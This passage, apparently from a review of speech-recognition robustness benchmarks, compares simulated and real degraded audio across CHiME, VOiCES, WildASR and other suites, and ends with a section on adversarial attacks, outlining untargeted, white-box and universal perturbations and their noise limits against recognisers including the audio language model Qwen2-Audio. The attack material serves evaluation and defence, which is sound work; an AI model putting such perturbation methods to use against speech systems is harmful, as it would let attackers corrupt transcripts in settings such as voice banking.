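The extra training left the public mean unchanged or slightly worse, but it removed about one in eleven errors on the dinner-party recordings. The public mean did not reflect this improvement because most of its recordings contain little noise or echo, and small losses, especially on telephone speech, outweighed any gains.

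The experiment also gives some evidence about causes. If training with noise and echo reduces errors on dinner-party recordings, noise or echo probably caused some of them. The experiment can't show which, because the team added both in the same round of training, and the further training may have helped by itself. Most of the errors remained, and overlapping and casual speech may explain many of these, since the team had already cleaned up the audio by combining 12 microphone channels.

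The "extreme" videos are the most acoustically difficult of the three groups, yet training with added noise and echo helped them least. Either something other than noise and echo makes them difficult, or the added noise was unlike the noise in the videos, so the label alone doesn't identify the cause of the errors.

Testing conditions separately makes the effect of training easier to interpret. *Mind the Accent Gap* (2026), which covers British accents in financial voice assistants, reports a WER of 6.0% on clean speech, 9.8% with reverberation, 11.8% with noise, 12.9% over a telephone channel, 20.0% with overlapping speech and 28.6% in a combined environment. Fine-tuned models narrowed the gap on telephone speech, which matched the material used for fine-tuning. Results from the combined environment alone could not have shown where the improvement came from.

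### Ruling out noise

A controlled test can also show that the obvious explanation for a high error rate is wrong. *Winning the Leaderboard, Losing the Distribution* (Gündüz, 2026) describes a version of Whisper, fine-tuned on 997 hours of Turkish, that had the best average on a Turkish leaderboard. On the leaderboard's private set, which its maintainer describes as "noisy real-world recordings", the fine-tuned model had a WER of 12.82%, compared with 11.87% for the unmodified model it was built from. Noise was the obvious explanation for the fine-tuned model's higher error rate.

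Another team built a test from 100 Turkish sentences in FLEURS, with 20 versions of each: the clean original, three levels of noise, four levels of compression with the Opus codec, and all 12 combinations of noise and compression.

| Condition | Unmodified model (WER, %) | Fine-tuned model (WER, %) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 6.55 | 9.18 | 2.63 |
| Noise | 9.12 | 12.03 | 2.91 |
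| Compression | 7.11 | 9.36 | 2.25 |
| Noise and compression | 13.01 | 15.59 | 2.58 |

The fine-tuned model is 2.6 points worse on clean speech and 2.9 points worse under noise, so noise widens the gap by only 0.3 points. Sensitivity to noise is therefore not the main problem on these sentences. Without the clean versions, the 2.9-point gap would have looked like good evidence that noise sensitivity was the main problem.

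The test rules out one explanation but doesn't establish the cause. The model had trained mostly on podcasts and other media, so it could have become worse at transcribing read sentences, Wikipedia vocabulary or something else. The test used only 100 sentences, and the 95% confidence interval for the average difference across all conditions runs from 1.14 to 4.22 points, so the small variations between rows mean little. Gündüz couldn't rerun models on the private recordings, so noise may still have contributed to the errors there.

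The same results show why the effect of a compound degradation is hard to divide between its parts. For the unmodified model, noise alone adds 2.57 points to the WER and compression alone adds 0.56, a total of 3.13, but together they add 6.46. About half of the increase therefore occurs only when both are present, so the errors cannot be correctly divided into "noise errors" and "compression errors", and a suite that applies perturbations one at a time would miss that half.

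### Why Canary and Whisper changed places

Shah and colleagues' best-known result is that models rank differently on their suite than on the Open ASR Leaderboard. NVIDIA's Canary, which led the leaderboard at the time, came fifth of the nine English models in the main comparison on the suite. Whisper large-v2, tenth on the leaderboard, came first. Shah and colleagues take this as evidence that their suite tests robustness more rigorously than the leaderboard does.

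The change in rank makes the disagreement look larger than it is. Whisper was tenth in a longer list, and the suite's main comparison left out some of the models between Whisper and Canary. The leaderboard also ranks models by WER, while the suite uses NWERD, so Canary could make fewer errors overall and still rank lower on the suite.

The benchmarks largely agree where they use the same kinds of recordings. In Shah and colleagues' results, Canary has a WER of 1.7% on clean LibriSpeech and 10.2% on TED-LIUM, compared with 3.9% and 12.0% for Whisper. For meetings recorded through headsets, adding the LibriSpeech WER back to the published WERD gives about 15.6% for Canary and 19.8% for Whisper. All three comparisons favour Canary, as the leaderboard does, though the suite's light text normalisation probably exaggerates Canary's lead.

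The reversal must therefore come from the other conditions or from the scoring. Canary's average NWERD is 4.5 points higher than Whisper's. The average weights nine categories equally, so each category's contribution to the gap is easy to calculate.

| Category | Canary's NWERD minus Whisper's | Share of the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Special effects | 12.2 | 30% |
| Room acoustics | 10.8 | 27% |
| Audio processing | 5.5 | 14% |
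| Social, distant microphone | 4.8 | 12% |
| Accents | 2.7 | 7% |
| Social, near microphone | 1.8 | 4% |
| Environmental noise | 1.3 | 3% |
| Computer-generated speech | 1.3 | 3% |
| White noise | −0.2 | 0% |

The category weights don't explain why Whisper ranks ahead of Canary. Whisper has the lower (better) score in eight of the nine categories, all except white noise, so Canary could rank first only if white noise had almost all the weight. The sound-quality weights can't change which model scores better in any single scenario either, because both models' scores are divided by the same number.

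The choice of effects explains much of the gap between Whisper and Canary. Without special effects and room acoustics, the gap shrinks from 4.5 points to 2.5, and Canary moves up from fifth to fourth, while Whisper stays first. It is therefore fairly secure that Whisper loses less accuracy than Canary, but Canary's exact rank depends on which perturbations are included.

The choice of real recordings also affects the comparison. Averaged over near and distant microphones, the WERD on AMI meetings is 22.8 points for Canary and 22.6 for Whisper, effectively a tie. On the CHiME-6 dinner parties, it is 42.2 and 35.1. Whisper's advantage in the social categories therefore comes almost entirely from the dinner parties, so it would be wrong to call Canary weak "in social settings". The results don't show what makes the dinner parties harder for it.

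The suite is more informative about the simulated conditions. Canary's weaknesses with echo, measured RIRs, and changes in speed and pitch probably need separate fixes. In the suite, "echo" means one quieter copy of the speech, delayed by up to a second. That resembles a bad conference call more than a room, where many reflections arrive within a fraction of a second. Training on more rooms might therefore not fix the echo problem, and training on either rooms or echo would not prepare a model for sped-up speech.

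The breakdown by perturbation shows the conditions in which Canary fails, but not why. Researchers could test whether less varied training data is the cause by training a Canary model with measured room acoustics or speed changes added to its data, one at a time, and checking whether WERD falls for that perturbation.

The leaderboard's order is also less certain than it looks. Oh (2026), in *Position*, compared every pair among the leaderboard's top 20 models in October 2025, when 0.11 points separated first place from second. In 35% of pairs, the model with the better average was ahead on no more than four of the eight datasets. In 32%, removing a single dataset could end its lead. Overall, 46% of pairs failed at least one of these tests or a third, which measures whether the difference is large compared with its variation between datasets. Only 9% of pairs differed significantly, but a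 significance test on eight datasets can detect only very consistent differences.

### What can be recovered from real recordings

Supporters of real recordings can reply that better documentation and statistics would solve much of the problem of tracing errors to their causes. *Toward Practical Automatic Speech Recognition and Post-Processing* (2024) proposes labelling test recordings with 24 types of noise and 13 speaker characteristics. Some datasets already have extensive labels, such as *Lahjoita puhetta* (2022), a large collection of spoken Finnish that lets researchers compare error rates by age, gender, dialect, topic and recording device.

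Labels also have limits. Dividing the ten-hour test set by each label produces quite small groups, and dividing it by several at once would leave very little speech in each. A difference between groups can also have more than one explanation. The Finnish recogniser did relatively poorly on young children, perhaps because it had trained on few of them or because children speak less clearly. *Accented Speech Recognition* (2022) notes that recording quality and background noise can vary by region, so recording conditions may explain an apparent effect of accent.

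Regression can separate such factors if the dataset records them. Liu, Veliche and Peng (2021), in *Model-Based Approach for Measuring the Fairness in ASR*, model the number of errors in each recording as

log(expected errors) = log(reference words) + group effect + speaker effect + effects of other recorded factors

The group might be women or men, and the other factors might include age or the wording of the sentence. Because the equation uses logarithms, each effect multiplies the error rate, so an effect of 0.1 means about 11% more errors. The speaker effect accounts for similarities between recordings of the same person, which tend to be similarly hard to transcribe. Because of these similarities, 100 recordings of one speaker provide less evidence than one recording from each of 100 speakers.

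Liu and colleagues tested the regression on simulated data in which two groups had the same underlying error rate. A nuisance factor that raised errors by 11% affected 90% of recordings in one group and 10% in the other. A plain comparison of WERs found a significant difference between the groups in 83.3% of 1,000 trials. The regression found one in 5.1%, close to the 5% expected by chance. In another simulation, with 100 speakers per group who varied widely, the false-alarm rates were 42.6% for the plain comparison and 5.2% for the regression.

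They then compared men and women on LibriSpeech. The table shows men's WER divided by women's, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Test portion | Plain comparison | Regression |
|---|---|---|
| "Clean" (40 speakers) | 0.86 (0.76 to 0.97) | 0.88 (0.67 to 1.14) |
| "Other" (33 speakers) | 1.34 (1.23 to 1.46) | 1.28 (0.93 to 1.76) |

In the plain comparison, the recogniser is significantly better for men on one portion and significantly worse for them on the second. Neither difference is significant in the regression, because a few unusual speakers could have produced both. Accounting for sentence wording further reduces the ratio on the "other" portion, to 1.19. The method is mainly useful here for showing that the data can't support a conclusion.

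The same approach can be applied to acoustics. *Causal Analysis of ASR Errors for Children* (2025) estimates how strongly several factors affect errors in real recordings of children. Age and the number of words spoken had the largest effects, followed by pronunciation and SNR. The first two affected substitutions most and deletions least. An average WER would not show these differences, and a suite that adds noise to adults' audiobooks would miss the effect of age.

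These methods can't adjust for a factor that the dataset doesn't document, such as a faulty microphone, or separate factors that always occur together. If every distant recording in a dataset is also noisy, a regression can't determine how many errors come from distance and how many from noise. The most reliable remedy is to record the same speech in two ways. AMI does this in real meetings, using headsets and distant microphones, so matched recordings need not be simulated.

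### Weaknesses that users never meet

Another reply is that a weakness matters only if users encounter it. In the invented example, A has a WER of 46% on reverberant speech, but it would still be the better choice for a service that receives 88% of its words from quiet recordings, 10% from noisy ones and 2% from reverberant ones. A's overall WER would then be 5.0%, compared with 6.7% for B. Similarly, Canary's sensitivity to speed and pitch matters for captioning edited videos but hardly at all for dictation.

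Someone who is only choosing between recognisers may not need to know what causes their errors. In *Mind the Accent Gap*, the correlation between models' average WER and their exact-match score, which gives no credit for a partly correct result, was −0.93. The average was therefore a good guide to which model to use, at least for that mix of conditions. A developer deciding what to repair needs the result for each condition and an estimate of how often that condition occurs. The developer has to get this estimate from a labelled sample of the intended users' own audio, because a perturbation suite can't supply it, and neither can a public dataset unless its recordings resemble theirs.

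## Whether simulated degradation predicts failure on real recordings

Simulation is the easiest way to get a separate result for each condition. A program can simulate how one clean recording would sound in hundreds of rooms and at any noise level, and the reference transcript stays correct. For *Mega-ASR*, Xie and colleagues generated 2.4 million degraded clips from clean speech because they found collecting difficult speech from online videos too expensive to scale up.

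Simulated degradation may leave out what makes real speech difficult to recognize. Barker, Marxer and colleagues (2017) raised this concern in *The CHiME challenges* about their own first two challenges, which added household noise to studio recordings. People speak differently in noise than in a studio, the chosen signal-to-noise ratios may not occur in practice, and sound reaches a real microphone in more varied ways than a few stored room responses can represent.

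A simulated test doesn't have to be realistic in every respect. Someone choosing a recogniser only needs it to rank systems in the same order as real recordings do. Someone estimating how many errors users will see needs the WER itself to match, and a developer needs real improvements to show up in the simulated score. The evidence that simulated results predict real ones is good for room echo, mixed for noise and combined effects, and poor for the way people speak.

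### One office, measured and simulated

*FFASR*, a far-field benchmark by Saini, Bezzam and colleagues (2026), has the closest match between simulated and measured results. They recorded 15 people reading in an anechoic chamber, which absorbs almost all reflections, and added the room acoustics afterwards. For one office, they paired each of 44 measured RIRs with a simulated counterpart. The office's RT60 was about 0.9 seconds with bare brick walls, 0.6 seconds with furniture and 0.3 seconds with sound-absorbing panels.

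Their simulator is more elaborate than the mirror-image method behind *RIR-Mega*. Below 2 kHz, it calculates how sound waves spread through the room and bend around obstacles, and above 2 kHz it uses a simpler geometric method.

Across the 15 leading systems, the mean WER was 4.4% on the original speech, 29.0% with the measured RIRs and 27.7% with the simulated ones. The simulation therefore reproduced about 95% of the increase. For individual systems, the measured WER minus the simulated one ranged from −2.5 to +2.8 points. The published standard deviations (6.7 for measured, 6.9 for simulated and 1.2 for the difference) also give the correlation between the two sets of scores:

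r = (6.7² + 6.9² − 1.2²) / (2 × 6.7 × 6.9) ≈ 0.98

Both the error rates and the ranking therefore carry over well, although two systems a point or two apart could still change places.

The comparison covers only one office, and seven of the eight authors work at Treble Technologies, an acoustic simulation company. The "measured" version also uses speech from the anechoic chamber, so the comparison tests the simulated room but not how people talk in a real one. It also doesn't validate simpler simulators. Ko and colleagues found simulated rooms almost as good as measured ones for training, but Saini and colleagues cite later work in which training with the more elaborate simulation gave a median WER on measured rooms up to 38% lower than training with the mirror-image method.

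They also simulated a moving speaker, which added 1.3 to 2.7 points on average at matched SNRs. They had no recordings of people walking around the office for comparison, so the size of the effect is less certain.

### Real and simulated noise in CHiME-4

CHiME-4 allows a similar check for noise. It reuses the CHiME-3 recordings, in which people read newspaper sentences from a hand-held tablet in four kinds of noisy place. To make a simulated test set, the organisers added separately recorded noise from the same kinds of place to sentences the same readers had recorded in a sound-insulated booth. Their software used the real recordings to estimate the SNR and how sound travelled from the reader's mouth to the tablet.

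Xie and colleagues tested 11 existing systems on both versions.

| System | Real (WER, %) | Simulated (WER, %) | Rank, real | Rank, simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-ASR | 4.66 | 6.11 | 1 | 2 |
| Step-Audio-2-mini | 5.35 | 7.06 | 2 | 3 |
| GPT-4o-transcribe | 5.36 | 7.57 | 3 | 5 |
| Whisper large-v3 | 5.65 | 8.39 | 4 | 7 |
| Kimi-Audio | 5.66 | 7.46 | 5 | 4 |
| Voxtral-Mini | 6.01 | 9.04 | 6 | 9 |
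| Gemini 3 Flash | 6.58 | 5.67 | 7 | 1 |
| Parakeet v3 | 6.61 | 8.82 | 8 | 8 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 6.62 | 8.13 | 9 | 6 |
| Canary-1B-v2 | 7.19 | 9.73 | 10 | 10 |
| Doubao-LLM ASR | 9.95 | 11.62 | 11 | 11 |

The system rankings on simulated and real recordings have a correlation of 0.68, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. Gemini 3 Flash accounts for much of the disagreement, and without it the correlation is 0.87. The simulated version is good enough to separate strong systems from weak ones, but its top-ranked system is not the best on the real recordings. It also overstates the difficulty, with an average WER of 8.1% compared with 6.3% on the real recordings.

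The simulation is less reliable about which places are difficult. These are Qwen3-ASR's results on the test recordings:

| Place | Real (WER, %) | Simulated (WER, %) |
|---|---|---|
| Bus | 6.59 | 6.06 |
| Café | 5.53 | 8.36 |
| Pedestrian area | 4.92 | 6.47 |
| Street junction | 4.85 | 8.64 |

The bus is the hardest place in the real recordings and the easiest in the simulated ones, and the street junction is the reverse. One possible reason is that speakers raised their voices beside traffic, which booth recordings can't reproduce. Another is that the bus's movement may have made some recording faults worse. *SuperM2M* (2024) reports that the real CHiME-4 recordings often contain microphone failures, clipping, movement of the speaker or the tablet, and uneven levels between neighbouring microphones.

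Older results show that tests with simulated noise can also miss an improvement on real recordings. In *Scenario Aware Speech Recognition* (2021), giving a recogniser information about its surroundings cut its WER on the real CHiME-4 test from 11.68% to 10.29%, while its WER on the simulated test went from 11.98% to 12.03%. A developer with only the simulated set would have discarded a change that removed about one in eight real errors. *Dereverberation of Autoregressive Envelopes for Far-field Speech Recognition* (2021) reports a similar result on CHiME-3, where a different way of representing the audio lowered the real WER from 14.0% to 12.0% but raised the simulated WER from 9.7% to 10.0%.

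In the CHiME-3 experiment, the real recordings were harder to recognise than the simulated ones, the opposite of Xie and colleagues' results. The CHiME-3 recogniser combined the signals from several microphones, so a failed microphone or uneven levels could have increased its errors more on real recordings. Since either type of recording can produce the higher WER, no fixed correction converts a simulated WER into a real one.

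The type of noise also matters, at least for training. *NOPE-HYPE* (2026) compares models trained with white noise, pink noise (which is stronger at low frequencies), recordings from 12 real environments and the output of a more detailed noise simulator. White noise was a poor substitute for the real recordings. Pink noise was somewhat better, and the detailed simulator came close to matching the recordings. A benchmark's white-noise score therefore probably doesn't predict performance in a café well.

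### Combined effects

Real degradations rarely occur alone, and *Mega-ASR* makes the most systematic attempt to simulate their combinations. Xie and colleagues use the seven kinds of degradation listed earlier, from noise to gaps in transmission, to build 54 scenarios. They describe all 54 as compound, but seven contain only one effect, so there are 47 combinations of two to five effects.

Distance, obstruction and strong echo describe the path from the speaker to the microphone, so a clip can have only one of them. The other four effects can occur with any of these or with each other. One severity value controls every effect in a clip, so when echo and noise occur together, strong echo always comes with strong noise. No clip can simulate a church with only faint background noise, for example.

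The effects also change when the program combines them, because it drops most processing steps that an earlier effect has already used. Simulated distance includes a filter that removes high frequencies, and the recording-equipment effect has one filter for high frequencies and one for low. Under the published procedure, the program skips both recording-equipment filters when it adds that effect to distant speech, so the clip keeps bass that they would normally remove.

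The simulation is useful for training. Xie and colleagues adjusted it until training on its output gave the best results on real recordings, and their final model lowered Qwen3-ASR's average WER on VOiCES from 8.94% to 7.35%. Their separate benchmark of 5,000 English and Mandarin clips can be used to judge the simulation as a test. It contains 3,500 synthetic clips and 1,500 real recordings from the internet and 16 participants. The table averages the published error rates of seven systems from other developers and shows how closely their rankings on real and simulated clips agree.

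| Effect | Real (%) | Simulated (%) | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 14.3 | 17.8 | 0.64 |
| Distance | 3.0 | 2.9 | 0.25 |
| Obstruction | 2.6 | 2.7 | 0.21 |
| Echo | 17.2 | 25.1 | 0.79 |
| Recording equipment | 12.9 | 23.6 | 0.79 |
| Electronic distortion | 2.9 | 6.1 | 0.61 |
| Gaps in transmission | 6.3 | 6.8 | 0.68 |
| Mixed | 6.2 | 9.5 | 0.68 |

Simulated distance and obstruction match real recordings almost exactly in average difficulty but rank the systems quite differently, perhaps because most of the scores are so close that small differences reorder them. Simulated echo and recording equipment are much harsher than the real conditions but preserve the ranking fairly well. The rank correlations are all rough because they cover only seven systems.

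The most serious reversal is in the noise results. GPT-4o-transcribe has an error rate of 13.2% on real noisy recordings and 45.8% on simulated ones, while Kimi-Audio has 35.1% on real and 14.6% on simulated. Ranking the models by the simulated clips would favor Kimi-Audio by 31 points, although it is 22 points worse on the real ones. The real and simulated sets contain different recordings, so differences in the speech itself may explain some of the reversal, and a few very long wrong transcripts could explain more.

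The mixed clips are easier on average than those with noise, echo or recording effects alone, in both the real and the simulated parts, so this benchmark doesn't show that combining effects makes recognition harder. The mixed clips may have milder settings or clearer speech.

VOiCES does show it, using speech replayed in real rooms. Xie and colleagues break down Qwen3-ASR's results there by noise and microphone. In the fourth room, its WERs were:

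| Background | Close microphone (%) | Distant microphone (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No added noise | 2.03 | 2.69 |
| Music | 2.40 | 12.43 |
| Television | 2.18 | 12.95 |
| Babble | 2.79 | 54.01 |

Distance alone adds 0.7 points to Qwen3-ASR's error rate and babble alone adds 0.8, but together they add 52. This is probably because speech reaches a close microphone much louder than the babble does, but loses that advantage across the room. Testing distance and babble separately would have suggested that the model handles both.

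A simulator can reproduce this interaction if it places the speaker and the noise in the same room and calculates the SNR at the microphone, as Saini and colleagues do, but not if it adds noise at a fixed SNR regardless of distance.

### Controlled degradation of real speech

Even in a perfect simulation of a room, the choice of voice can change the result. Tay and colleagues built the WildASR benchmark entirely from recordings of real people speaking English, Chinese, Japanese or Korean. They tested seven systems on degraded audio, different groups of speakers, and difficult material such as very short or cut-off sentences.

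For the degraded audio they used read sentences from FLEURS and conversations from MagicData, and applied the same five kinds of change to both:

- reverberation in simulated rooms, with RT60s of 0.4, 0.8 and 1.6 seconds;
- a simulated distance of 4, 8 or 16 metres, with the room kept the same;
- telephone processing, with either the G.711 or the GSM standard;
- three or five gaps of steady noise, each lasting 0.2 or 0.4 seconds, inserted between stretches of speech;
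- clipping, which flattens the loudest 40% of the signal's values.

The table shows the average increase in WER for English.

| Degradation | Read speech (points) | Conversation (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Reverberation | 5.3 | 12.0 |
| Distance | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| Telephone, G.711 | 6.3 | 0.6 |
| Telephone, GSM | 1.1 | 3.0 |
| Noise gaps | 2.5 | 67.7 |
| Clipping | 11.5 | 10.7 |

The noise gaps add at most two seconds of sound and cover none of the words. They are one of the mildest changes on read speech, but they raise the WER on conversational speech from 19.9% to 87.6%. A suite built only on read sentences would have missed this effect almost completely.

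The contrast is even larger in Japanese and Korean, where the gaps add about 120 points to the character error rate on conversation and no more than seven on read speech. In Chinese, they add 10.3 points on conversation and 5.4 on read speech. Gemini 3 Pro's average error rate over the four languages was 61.2% on conversations with gaps and 3.8% on clean read speech, so a single weak system isn't responsible. The cause is uncertain because the two sources differ in speakers and recording conditions as well as speaking style.

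Some of the other differences in the table come from a single system. Distance increases the average WER more for read English than for conversation because of Deepgram's Nova 2, which had a WER of 71.0% on the distant read speech while the other six systems had between 5.1% and 8.9%. Without Nova 2, the average increase on read speech is 2.8 points instead of 11.7. Qwen2-Audio's WER of 48.3% also accounts for nearly all of the G.711 increase on read speech, and the average increase for the other six systems is only 0.3 points.

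Human annotators averaged a 4.7% error rate on a sample from WildASR, so most of the audio is intelligible. But this average doesn't show how well people cope with the hardest conditions.

### Children, older speakers and accents

Testing on synthetic voices can hide most of the errors a recognizer makes on real speech. Whisper large-v3 had a WER of 21.7% on recordings of English-speaking children, but only 3.7% when Tay and colleagues generated the same sentences in synthetic child voices. They found that the synthetic voices imitated a child's pitch but lacked the hesitations and unsteady pronunciation.

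The reported comparison covers only one recogniser, and the real set contains just 300 clips. Better sound quality may also have made the synthetic speech easier to recognise. But all seven systems had trouble with the real children's speech, with WERs between 18.2% and 29.4%, so a test on synthetic children's speech would probably be badly misleading.

Adults were much easier in English. The systems had WERs between 0.2% and 2.9% for older speakers and between 2.2% and 6.8% for accented ones. The Chinese error rates were far higher:

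| Group | English (WER, %) | Chinese (CER, %) |
|---|---|---|
| Accented speakers | 2.2–6.8 | 7.5–62.5 |
| Children | 18.2–29.4 | 23.4–65.1 |
| Older speakers | 0.2–2.9 | 18.6–52.6 |

Qwen2-Audio was the best system for all three Chinese groups. The English and Chinese recordings aren't comparable, so the table can't show that age matters more in Chinese. The older English speakers are 50 or over and come from a collection made for speech synthesis, while the Chinese recordings are conversations between very old people. Some of the Chinese scores are also unstable. When Tay and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro ten wordings of the same instruction, its error rate on Chinese children had a standard deviation of 46 points. In English, the standard deviation was never above 0.6.

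WildASR was written entirely by employees of Boson AI, which makes the Higgs Audio speech models. None of the seven models tested is Boson AI's, but the company could benefit from evidence that competing systems fail.

### Testing on real recordings alone

Another speech company, Hume AI, avoids simulated degradation altogether. Ayllon, Baird and colleagues (2026), in *RW-Voice-EQ Bench*, evaluate speech generation, spoken conversation and the understanding of voices as well as recognition. For recognition, they tested 40 systems on four private English datasets with about 17 hours of audio in total:

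- 230 clips of speakers with 23 accents;
- 620 clips of emotional speech, in 15 categories;
- 460 clips with background sound, 315 with noise and 145 with music;
- 14,142 segments from two-person conversations, which make up 15.4 hours of the total.

The first three sets come from online videos. At least three people corrected each clip's machine-made transcript. The overall score weights the four datasets equally. ElevenLabs' Scribe v2 had the lowest average WER, at 6.72%, and led on accents, emotion and background sound. Qwen3-ASR had the second-lowest average among those the researchers highlight, at 7.43%. It led on conversation, with 6.45% compared with Scribe's 7.32%.

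The ten best systems made far more errors with noise (WERs of 12.5% to 19.5%) than with music (2.6% to 4.0%). The noise and music clips come from different videos, so the noise may have been louder. But Qwen3-ASR also made more errors with babble than with music at the distant microphones in VOiCES, where the speech was known and the room was the same. The gap varied widely by room, from 46.6% with babble and 33.8% with music in the third room to 54.0% and 12.4% in the fourth.

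The results for accents and emotion involve differences in speech that noise recordings and RIRs cannot add. Among the systems Ayllon and colleagues highlight, the WER was 2.2 to 8.0 points higher for non-native speakers than for native speakers. All ten of the best systems made more errors on excited or joyful speech than on angry or frightened speech, with WERs of 7.8% and 4.2% respectively for Scribe. Making a neutral reading louder or higher in pitch does not reproduce how someone pronounces words while laughing.

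Hume also makes speech models. None of them is among the 40 recognisers, but the company had a large influence on the test. Its software selected the emotional clips and those with background sound, and a quarter of the overall score depends on emotional speech, a field in which Hume has products to promote. Outsiders also can't check the transcripts, because the recordings are private.

The benchmark has no simulated versions of its recordings, so it can't measure how well a simulation would have predicted these results. Researchers could adapt CHiME-4's design to test this by recording the same people chatting, laughing and interrupting each other in a quiet room and in a noisy one, adding matching noise to the quiet recordings, and comparing error rates on the simulated and real noisy speech.

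## Whether adversarial attacks belong in the same benchmark

A simulated café is a good test if it resembles a real one. An adversarial perturbation is designed only to make a recogniser fail, so it doesn't have to resemble any real setting. Shah and colleagues still include attacks in their suite, arguing that recognisers in high-stakes settings are prime targets.

There is good evidence that tests with ordinary noise miss vulnerability to adversarial attacks, so it needs a separate test. Comparisons of how well recognisers resist attacks are much less reliable, because the result depends on the attack as well as the recogniser. A benchmark can reasonably include attacks if it reports their results separately, but adding those results to an overall robustness score would be misleading.

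### Kinds of attack

An untargeted attack succeeds if the transcript is wrong in any way, while a targeted attack has to produce a sentence the attacker has chosen. Żelasko, Joshi and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses for Speech Recognition Systems*, tested both and described the untargeted kind as denial of service. Researchers compare the output of an untargeted attack with what the speaker said, so a high WER means the attack worked, but they compare the output of a targeted attack with the attacker's sentence, so a low WER means success. Some papers instead report an attack success rate, which they confusingly abbreviate to "ASR".

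Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's design and weights and can calculate how each small change to the audio would affect the output. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only submit recordings and look at the results. An attacker can also compute a perturbation on one model and try it on another, though it may not transfer.

Finally, a perturbation can be fitted to one recording (utterance-specific) or meant to work on any recording (utterance-agnostic). In *Universal Adversarial Perturbations for Speech Recognition Systems*, Neekhara, Hussain and colleagues (2019) computed a single nine-second perturbation for Mozilla's DeepSpeech. It changed the transcript by more than half its length on 89% of new recordings. At its peak, the perturbation was about 32 dB quieter than the speech, roughly the difference between a quiet room's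 background sound and someone talking. Random noise with the same peak was far less effective.

Shah and colleagues use one utterance-specific attack and one utterance-agnostic attack. Both are untargeted and white-box.

### The objective and the noise limit

To evaluate an utterance-specific attack, software searches for the perturbation δ that does the most harm within a noise limit. With recording x, correct transcript y, recogniser M and loss L, which measures how far the recogniser's output is from the correct transcript, the objective is

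maximise L(M(x + δ), y), subject to SNR(x, δ) ≥ the chosen limit

The SNR here treats the perturbation as the noise, so the formula for adding noise at a chosen SNR becomes an upper limit. With ‖x‖ as the square root of the sum of the squared samples,

‖δ‖ ≤ 10^(−SNR/20) × ‖x‖

At 20 dB, the perturbation can have at most a tenth of the speech's amplitude, or a hundredth of its energy. The suite's other levels of 40, 30 and 10 dB allow 1%, 3.2% and 31.6% of the amplitude. Shah and colleagues print the SNR inequality backwards in their main text, which would require a minimum amount of noise instead of a maximum, but they give it correctly in their appendix.

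The suite's four levels differ in audibility. Olivier and Raj (2022), in *Recent improvements of ASR models in the face of adversarial attacks*, treat 20 dB as roughly the limit for noise that doesn't disturb comprehension, and 30 to 40 dB as roughly imperceptible. An average over all four levels therefore combines perturbations that few people would notice with some that are obvious.

Other evaluations limit the largest change to any single sample, which makes their results hard to compare with the suite's. *Attacker's Noise Can Manipulate Your Audio-based LLM in the Real World* (2025), which tests the speech language model Qwen2-Audio, uses limits of 0.01 and 0.1 on a scale where the loudest possible sample is 1. For speech with an average amplitude of 0.05, the SNR is at least 14 dB under the first limit but can fall to −6 dB under the second, where the perturbation has twice the amplitude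 of the speech.

### Speech Robust Bench's results

The table shows the WERD, in points, for the nine English models in the suite's main comparison. A dash marks a result missing from the published breakdown by dataset.

| Model | Utterance-specific, LibriSpeech | Utterance-specific, TED-LIUM | Utterance-specific, average | Utterance-agnostic, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| wav2vec 2.0 large | 44.3 | 17.9 | 31.1 | 16.6 |
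| HuBERT XL | 54.4 | 19.1 | 36.8 | 13.9 |
| wav2vec 2.0 large, self-trained | 58.0 | 24.0 | 41.0 | 7.0 |
| Whisper large-v2 | 43.6 | 63.6 | 53.6 | 6.2 |
| Whisper medium | 51.9 | 61.3 | 56.6 | 3.7 |
| Canary 1B | 61.7 | – | 61.7 | 14.8 |
| Parakeet transducer 1.1B | – | – | 69.1 | 10.9 |
| Parakeet CTC 1.1B | – | – | 71.2 | 8.4 |
| Whisper base | 96.7 | 80.3 | 88.5 | 2.7 |

Wav2vec 2.0 large has the lowest average WERD under utterance-specific attacks, at 31.1 points compared with 53.6 for Whisper large-v2, and Shah and colleagues conclude that wav2vec models are the most robust to attacks. But the lead over Whisper comes entirely from TED-LIUM, where wav2vec scores 17.9 and Whisper 63.6. On LibriSpeech the two are nearly equal, at 44.3 and 43.6. Shah and colleagues note the difference between the datasets but don't explain it. The wav2vec model may really resist attacks on TED talks, or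 the search for adversarial perturbations may have worked badly on those recordings.

Canary's average is also hard to compare with the others because it comes from LibriSpeech alone. Canary trails the self-trained wav2vec model by 20.7 points in the averages but by only 3.7 points on LibriSpeech.

Under utterance-agnostic attacks, the models rank in nearly the opposite order. Whisper base, the worst of the nine under utterance-specific attacks, is the best here, and wav2vec 2.0 large is the worst. The results again depend on the dataset. On LibriSpeech, wav2vec 2.0 large has a WERD of 29.0 and Whisper large-v2 has 3.4, while on TED-LIUM they have 4.2 and 9.0. Averaged over both kinds of attack, Whisper large-v2 does better on LibriSpeech (23.5 against 36.6) and wav2vec 2.0 large does better on TED-LIUM (11.0 against 36.3), so these results don't show that either model is more robust to attacks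 in general.

Architecture doesn't explain the results well either. Shah and colleagues report that CTC models resist attacks best, but most of the CTC models they tested belong to the wav2vec and HuBERT families. Parakeet CTC has the second-highest utterance-specific WERD in the table, two points worse than the matching transducer.

WERD also leaves out the errors that a model already makes on clean speech, as it did in the accent results. In Spanish, the base wav2vec model has the lowest WERD under utterance-specific attacks, 33.8 compared with 65.0 for Whisper large-v2, but its WER on clean speech is 25.7% and Whisper's is 5.8%. Their WERs under attack are therefore about 59.5% and 70.8%, a gap of 11 points, compared with a gap of 31 in WERD.

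WERD also has no upper limit, and Whisper tiny's is 269.9 points in Spanish. For an attacker who just wants a useless transcript, this is hardly better than a WER of 100%, but it can dominate an average. *Are Deep Speech Denoising Models Robust to Adversarial Noise?* (Schwarzer, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by counting any WER above 100% as 100%.

Shah and colleagues exclude adversarial attacks from the average NWERD because each model receives different attacked audio. The sound-quality scores would differ between models, so the normalised results would not be comparable. The attacks therefore did not affect Whisper large-v2's first place on the suite.

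### What ordinary noise tests miss

In a noise test, a failure that occurs once in a million recordings hardly affects the score, and most users will never encounter it. But an attacker can search for that failure and cause it deliberately. This matters wherever someone gains from an error. Olivier and Raj give voice banking and home security as examples.

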